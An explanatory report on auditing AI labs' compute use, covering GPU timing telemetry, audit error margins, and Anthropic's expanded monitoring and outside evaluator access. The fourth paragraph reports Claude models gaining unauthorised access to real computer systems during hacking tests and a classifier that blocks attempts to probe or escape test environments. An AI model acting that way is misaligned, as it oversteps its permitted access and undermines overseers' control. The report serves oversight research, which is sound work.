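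People checking a lab's compute use may trust neither the lab nor the chip's manufacturer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests ways to tell whether a GPU is busy without relying on the manufacturer's own counters. The method runs small calculations on the chip and measures how long they take, since they slow down when other work competes for the processor or its memory. The tests found meaningful patterns of use, but these are statistical signs of activity rather than an exact count of GPU-hours, and they don't show what the work was for.

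Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify a company's figures. They consider the basic version of their scheme too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to mislead. That may be accurate enough for a public breakdown of compute. In the example week, though, 6% of the total is about 7,900 GPU-hours, more than four fifths of what all 950 small jobs used.

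### Changes at Anthropic since August

In April, Anthropic was hoping to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. At the end of August, soon after the risk report, it announced wider offline monitoring. This should have narrowed some of the gaps in the table above, though Anthropic published no new sampling rates with the announcement. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, the kind of mistake that preceded the deleted jobs.

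Anthropic disclosed another gap in the same announcement. In July, it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the rest, software had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It discovered the incidents after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to investigate. For its own tests, it has since added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check on research jobs could reduce unobserved compute much more than offline monitoring does, but this classifier looks for escapes and doesn't assess the purpose of an experiment.

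The company's larger goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep complete central logs of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for problems caused by people as well as agents. In August, thezvi judged that the company was not that close to achieving this.

Outsiders may also get to check the records. In September, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had given METR, which evaluates AI models, the same access to internal systems as an employee. If that access includes the scheduler's records, an evaluator could choose its own random sample of jobs instead of relying on examples the company selects.
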